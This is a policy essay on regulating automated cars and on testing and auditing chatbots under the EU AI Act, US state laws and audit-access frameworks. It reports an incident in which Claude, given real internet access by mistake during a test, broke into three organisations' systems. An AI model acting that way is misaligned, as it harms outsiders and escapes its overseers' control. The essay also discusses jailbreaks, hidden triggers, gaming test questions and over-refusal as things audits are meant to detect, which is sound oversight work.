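| R155 | Proof that the link to remote staff is secure and that the car logs attacks on its systems | The blocking itself |
| New UN rules on automated driving | A safety case that covers blocking, backed by tests and fleet data | A test by the authority, which is optional |
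| British Act | Evidence that the car is as safe as with a careful and competent driver | How long passengers had to wait, unless someone sets a limit |
| US federal rules | Crash reports, and internal records in a defect investigation | Anything before launch, and blockings without a crash |
| California's rules | Permit documents and the plan for working with police | What happens before police arrive |

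The UN rules and the British Act both compare the car with a human driver, but that comparison is less helpful for deliberate interference. Some careful drivers would back away from a man hammering on the window, while others would lock the doors and wait. Consumer Reports and the Alliance, which disagree about much else, both object that the draft UN rule doesn't define how to measure equivalence to such a driver. For a boxed-in car, a limit on waiting time and a ban on contact with people would be much easier to check.

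R155 is useful in one case, where a company relies on remote staff to rescue passengers and an attacker jams the car's connection, then stands in front of it. This defeats both protections at once. R155 lists denial of service through communication channels as a threat, so the security assessment ought to cover the jamming. The safety case should then describe what the car does when someone is blocking it and remote staff can't connect to it.

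### Manufacturers' objections and the case for independent tests

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most of the American car industry, supported adoption of the global rule but objected to much of what independent assessment would involve. It argues that reviews before launch would delay technology that could save lives, and that no country currently has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth the draft calls for. The draft set no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal one. The Alliance also fears that extensive documentation would stop companies from changing designs they need to keep improving.

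The argument about delay is strong if the cars are safer than human drivers, because each month without them then leads to deaths they could have prevented, but it applies mainly to a review of the entire system. Staging 59 blockings on a track would take about ten hours, at perhaps ten minutes each, and require a few ordinary vehicles and a soft dummy. A company could carry passengers during the tests if it agreed to a deadline for fixing any faults they revealed. That seems a fair compromise for a hazard that has frightened many riders but, as far as public accounts show, seriously injured very few. However, a fault that might kill people would justify a test before launch.

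The Alliance points out that a safety case reveals years of engineering work, and that American courts can force companies to hand over internal documents. If a company writes frankly about a weakness, plaintiffs could later use that document against it. The Alliance therefore wants confidentiality agreements for reviewers, redacted public versions, and limits on the use of safety analyses in court. The first two requests are sensible, but the third is harder to accept because an injured passenger may have no other way to learn that the company knew about the danger.

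Deliberate interference adds a reason for secrecy that the Alliance doesn't mention. If a company published exactly how close a person must stand to hold its car in place, it would help attackers. But a tester can know such details and publish only whether the car met the agreed limits. The tester should also keep some scenarios secret from the company, which might otherwise tune its software to them.

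Consumer Reports argues that without independent assessment, a safety case risks becoming a "documentation exercise" in which only the manufacturer decides whether its car is safe enough. The Alliance answers that reviewers inside the company could be independent enough if they are separate from the team that built the car, and that audits of the manufacturer's own tests could replace tests by the authority. Internal reviewers know the system better and can start sooner, but they are also least likely to question an assumption the entire company shares, such as the belief that a stationary car with locked doors is safe.

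An audit of the company's own tests has the same limitation, since it can show that engineers ran their tests properly but not that they chose the right ones. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the new rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology. Authorities that lack the staff to review a full safety case could begin with a few narrow tests of their own. Blocking is a good candidate because testing it requires no access to the company's software.

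## Legal duties and proposals to test and audit chatbots

Unlike a carmaker, a chatbot developer can release a new product in Europe without official approval. But the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to test their models by attacking them, and lets a regulator check the results. Businesses that build ordinary chatbots on those models have no such duty. American law mostly requires developers to publish their plans.

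### Which models developers must attack

The Act distinguishes general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, from the products companies build with them. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add others. The threshold is easy to check but crude, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer calculations.

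Article 55 requires developers of these models to carry out and document adversarial testing, which for a chatbot's model largely means red teaming. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET summarises. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A developer therefore has to test whether users can get the model to help with a nerve agent, but does not have to test whether they can get it to sell a car for a dollar. The Act does not set a minimum number of hours for testing or a pass mark.

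Article 55 doesn't specify who must do the testing, and an introductory paragraph of the Act allows testers from inside or outside the company. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, nevertheless told reporters in November 2026 that the Act requires developers to have outside experts test a very capable model, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The detailed requirement is in a separate document, the Code of Practice.

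### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code is voluntary, but CSET explains that regulators will assume a company that follows it complies with the Act, while other companies must prove compliance another way. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code.

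Companies that sign the Code must test their models for systemic risks and also have qualified independent evaluators do so. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days to test for most risks. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internals, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Companies must also test how well their safeguards withstand jailbreaking.

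A company doesn't need outside evaluators if it searched properly and found no qualified ones, or if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that has already been through the process. To use the second exception, the company must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk. But a company that hasn't tested the new model's safeguards thoroughly may not know they are weaker.

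After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate against those who follow its rules, or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. These terms are less restrictive than the confidentiality agreements for jailbreak bounties. However, they protect only evaluators the company has accepted, and a jailbreak that still works is an obvious reason for a longer delay.

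Once a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and 15 to report other serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must also investigate whether somebody got around its safeguards.

A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm doesn't trigger any of these deadlines, so Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 probably would not have counted as a serious incident. Anthropic might still have had to update its Model Report, in which a developer tells the regulator why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The Code requires an update when new evidence seriously undermines that reasoning.

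### What the EU could enforce by late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order corrections. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the Office can restrict a model's availability in serious cases, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

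The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such an evaluation works. The Commission can demand whatever access suits its purpose, including the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and everything the developer's own employees can use. It can make the developer switch off logging so the company can't see what the evaluators try. In an emergency, if it has initial evidence of a violation, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

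The AI Office has started by requesting information from companies, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Some requests covered copyright and training data, while others covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

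The AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations may open in December or January. The Commission confirms only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies. It has not fined either company.

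Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers a model its developer is still testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Whatever the outcome, these cases can't establish how well a model must resist jailbreaks, because no user tricked the models into attacking anyone.

They do show the limits of relying on companies' own reports. Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Jailbreaks are probably even easier to miss, because a successful one can look like an ordinary conversation.

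### What the Act asks of a shop's chatbot

A customer-service chatbot must tell people they are dealing with AI, no later than their first interaction with it, unless this is already obvious. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) place this duty on the system's provider, which will often be a supplier such as Fullpath rather than the shop. The guidelines exclude simple automatic replies that don't use AI. The label "powered by ChatGPT" on the Chevrolet dealer's chat window would probably have come close to meeting the requirement.

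This duty does not address whether users can manipulate the chatbot. The chatbot's supplier may benefit from the tests that the underlying model's developer had to do, but those tests check whether the model helps with weapons and cyberattacks, not whether it offers false discounts. National authorities enforce the disclosure rule for most such chatbots, while the AI Office enforces it for those that come from the same company as the model, such as ChatGPT.

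Stricter rules, including a requirement to resist adversarial attacks, will apply to "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and credit. A chatbot that screens job applicants could fall under them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

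It seems reasonable not to require an audit of every shop's chatbot, because a prank usually does little more than embarrass the shop. Testing is more justified when a chatbot can look up orders or help recover passwords, since a successful attack could hurt other customers. The supplier could run one set of tests for all the shops that use its product. Such tests would have revealed most of the flaws that Kaya and colleagues found in chatbot plugins.

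### State laws and the missing federal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large developers of the most advanced AI models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the law's central requirement, which is that developers write, publish and comply with a framework explaining how they assess and handle catastrophic risks. The framework must include the thresholds at which they consider a model's abilities dangerous. Developers must also describe their use of outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to hire any.

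According to METR, 12 companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and all 12 policies described how the company might update them. SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable, so a developer that promises a red-team test and skips it can face a penalty of up to $1 million. Because developers that promise less have less to comply with, the law gives cautious companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

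New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under the California law. Neither state requires developers to pass an independent test before release.

President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed a broader reporting duty, requiring developers of certain powerful models to share test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Government testers at CAISI now work with developers largely by agreement, so when officials lost confidence in Fable 5's safeguards, they had no established procedure for ordering a test, setting a deadline and deciding what result would let the model return.

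### The proposals of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks and submit to outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

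Evaluators based inside an AI company could attack a model before its release and learn of each update as it happened, whereas visiting testers often get only a few weeks. But because these evaluators would work alongside the people they evaluate, they might become reluctant to embarrass them. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce that problem, although they would know less about each company's systems.

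David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term describes an industry shaping rules for its own benefit, for instance by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. Testing alone is unlikely to be too expensive for frontier developers. Ten specialists working for a month, or about 1,500 hours, would cost $300,000 at $200 an hour, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The charge is more plausible if the largest companies also write the test, or if the duty is later extended to small developers. Much of this concern would be addressed if a government body designed the tests and models below a set capability threshold were exempt.

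International promises are weaker still. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Unlike the EU's Code, which defines its exceptions, the Call doesn't define "where appropriate". A company that tests nothing can maintain that testing wasn't appropriate, so it would be very hard to show that anyone had broken the promise.

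### What an auditor can conclude from each kind of access

Outside testers' access ranges from an ordinary user account to months inside the company. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send queries and read the answers can't examine a system rigorously. The table applies their categories of access to an audit of a chatbot's safeguards.

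| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send messages, including attacks developed on other models | That a particular attack works | Whether untried attacks would work |
| Model internals | Use the model's own calculations to search for attacks; retrain it | Whether it resists stronger attacks, and what abilities its refusals hide | Whether the company notices and stops real attackers |
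| Company documents and staff | Read training records, internal tests and logs; question engineers | Whether the company tested for the right dangers and acted on the results | Whether the system behaves as the documents describe |

An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the messages a chatbot accepts. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which are worth trying, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that this approach misses jailbreaks and hidden triggers. An auditor with access to the chatbot's internals can use a program to calculate which small change to a message would most weaken a refusal, much as sticker attacks use a sign detector's own calculations. That auditor can also retrain a copy of the chatbot to see whether a dangerous ability returns.

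Querying a chatbot also doesn't show how well each safeguard works on its own. Suppose two chatbots each let through 0.5% of attacks. In the first, the model fails to refuse 10% of attacks and the safety classifier misses 5% of those. In the second, the model never refuses and the classifier misses 0.5%. Queries would show the same failure rate for both, but anyone who finds a disguise that the second chatbot's classifier can't recognise gets past its only protection.

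A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying weakness. Casper and colleagues therefore want every auditor to disclose what access they had, so that readers can judge how far to trust a passing result.

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by the algorithm auditor Cathy O'Neil, rejects most of this. O'Neil argues that an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and that finding the cause is a job for engineers. A system that consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests is acceptable whatever its internal reasoning. Instead of inventing inputs, O'Neil's audits use all the available historical data on how a system treated real people.

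That is a strong argument for audits of lending or medical software, where next year's applicants will mostly resemble last year's. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because attackers look for messages that nobody has sent before. O'Neil's method also needs historical data from the company, in addition to queries. Casper and colleagues would count much of that data as contextual information from outside the model, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

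O'Neil is right that queries are enough to prove a failure. If an auditor with an ordinary account gets working instructions for a cyberattack, the company can't dismiss the result by pointing to the model's internals. Deeper access matters most when the auditor finds no failure through queries. It can also produce false alarms, because a weakness that shows up only with access to the model's calculations may be impossible for an ordinary user to find. Such a weakness still matters if somebody might steal the weights or the developer plans to publish them.

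### Secrecy, security and independence

Developers have good reason to restrict access to weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without safety classifiers or account bans, and can train away its refusals. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work with weights without being able to copy them. The company can run the auditor's programs on its own computers and return the results, or let the auditor work in a secure room. Confidentiality agreements can add legal protection, as they do for audits in other industries.

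These measures address the objection about weights fairly well. Documents are harder to protect, because an auditor has to read them and can remember what they contain. The Commission's regulation requires its experts to keep business secrets confidential and follow security procedures, and a developer can object if it thinks an expert doesn't meet the criteria. In 2021, Google told the EU that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify an AI system than access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

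Outside testers can also cause accidents. KultureGeek reports that a configuration error at Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic, gave Claude real internet access during an exercise that was meant to be simulated. Claude then got into the systems of three organisations, partly by exploiting weak passwords. A law that requires outside testing should therefore set security standards for the testers.

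Independent evaluators are hard to find because few teams can break the best-defended models, and many of them have worked for the developers. When the European Commission assesses an expert's independence from a developer, it considers shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as any contracts between the two over at least the previous 12 months, but it doesn't automatically exclude everyone with such ties. Under the Code, by contrast, the company chooses its own evaluators. The Commission has asked experts to help it develop requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications.

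O'Neil warns of another conflict of interest, in which an auditor who also earns money from repairs has a reason to find problems, especially ones that are easy to fix. Red teams often help developers repair what they find, which is useful before release, but a regulator should get its final verdict from someone else.

### Grades of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These would distinguish an audit based on two weeks of queries from one based on a year inside the company, even if both found no serious weakness. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems at AAL-1 to continuous verification at AAL-4, which should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for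 frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The levels grade the audit, not the chatbot. An AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a model is easy to jailbreak. Companies might advertise a high level as a safety rating, so auditors should always publish the level next to the finding.

A regulator could match the audit level to the possible harm. An AAL-1 audit may be enough for a chatbot whose worst failure is an offensive answer, but a model that can find serious software flaws should get a higher-level audit. The highest level would require extensive access and constant checking, and probably no one could carry out such an audit today.

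### A worked example

Suppose a regulator asks whether a chatbot resists determined users who want help with cyberattacks. This question is too vague to test, because "determined" could mean spending an evening on the attempt or spending a year. The regulator and the auditor first have to restate it as specific claims that a test could disprove. The table gives four such claims, with invented limits.

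| Claim | Evidence needed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled person needs at least 500 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak | 1,500 hours of attacks through ordinary accounts, with no success | A success within the first 25 hours |
| The company suspends an account within a day of its 50th blocked attack | Test accounts unknown to the staff, and the company's logs | Test accounts that stay open |
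| The company blocks a reported jailbreak and close variations within a week | Repair records and a new round of attacks | A slightly reworded version that still works |
| The chatbot wrongly refuses at most 2% of harmless questions | 1,000 real questions that reviewers judged harmless | 30 or more refusals |

The figures in the first row assume that testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate. If a jailbreak takes 500 hours on average, the chance of finding none in *h* hours is

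e^(−*h*/500).

For 1,500 hours this is about 5%, so a test of that length with no success supports the claim at 95% confidence. Ten full-time testers could finish it in the 20 business days the Code suggests. If the claim were true, a success within the first 25 hours would have only about a 5% chance. One success later in the test would be inconclusive, and the auditor would then need about 2,370 hours in total, with no second success, to support the claim.

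The rate may not be steady, because attackers improve with practice, as they did in Anthropic's public demo. The same testers should therefore stay for the whole month. Even so, the result wouldn't cover an attacker who spends half a year on the problem.

An audit's results depend on the testers' tools as well as their hours. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people attack shopping chatbots with and without help from AI agents. With help, their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would rise from 34% to 78%. An audit without such tools could therefore badly underestimate what real users can do.

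AI can also weaken the judging of answers, since participants in the same study often accepted its assessments and draft reports with few changes. People should check a random sample of the answers that the AI marked as harmless, because a missed jailbreak would make the chatbot look safer than it is. Practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed also wanted to know which kinds of attack the auditors had covered and whether a successful attack could be repeated after a repair.

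An auditor can test the first claim with ordinary accounts alone, but not the others. The auditor can see that an account is still open, but needs the company's logs to learn whether anyone noticed the attacks. The last claim is necessary because a chatbot that refuses everything would satisfy the other three.

Updating the model, its safety classifiers, its standing instructions or its tools can make the findings out of date. A new model would justify repeating the whole test. Repeating it after every small change would be impractical, but a 150-hour check would catch a severe weakening of the safeguards. If an update cut the average time needed to find a jailbreak from 500 hours to 50, the check would find one 95% of the time. If the update only halved the average time, the check would miss the change more often than not.

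The findings can also become outdated even if the chatbot stays the same, because attackers get better tools and share what they learn. The Code generally requires developers to update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, and six months would also be a sensible time limit for the audit. If somebody publishes a working universal jailbreak, the 500-hour claim stops being valid that day. The regulator would also need the company to report every update, because an auditor with only an ordinary account might not notice that the chatbot had changed.
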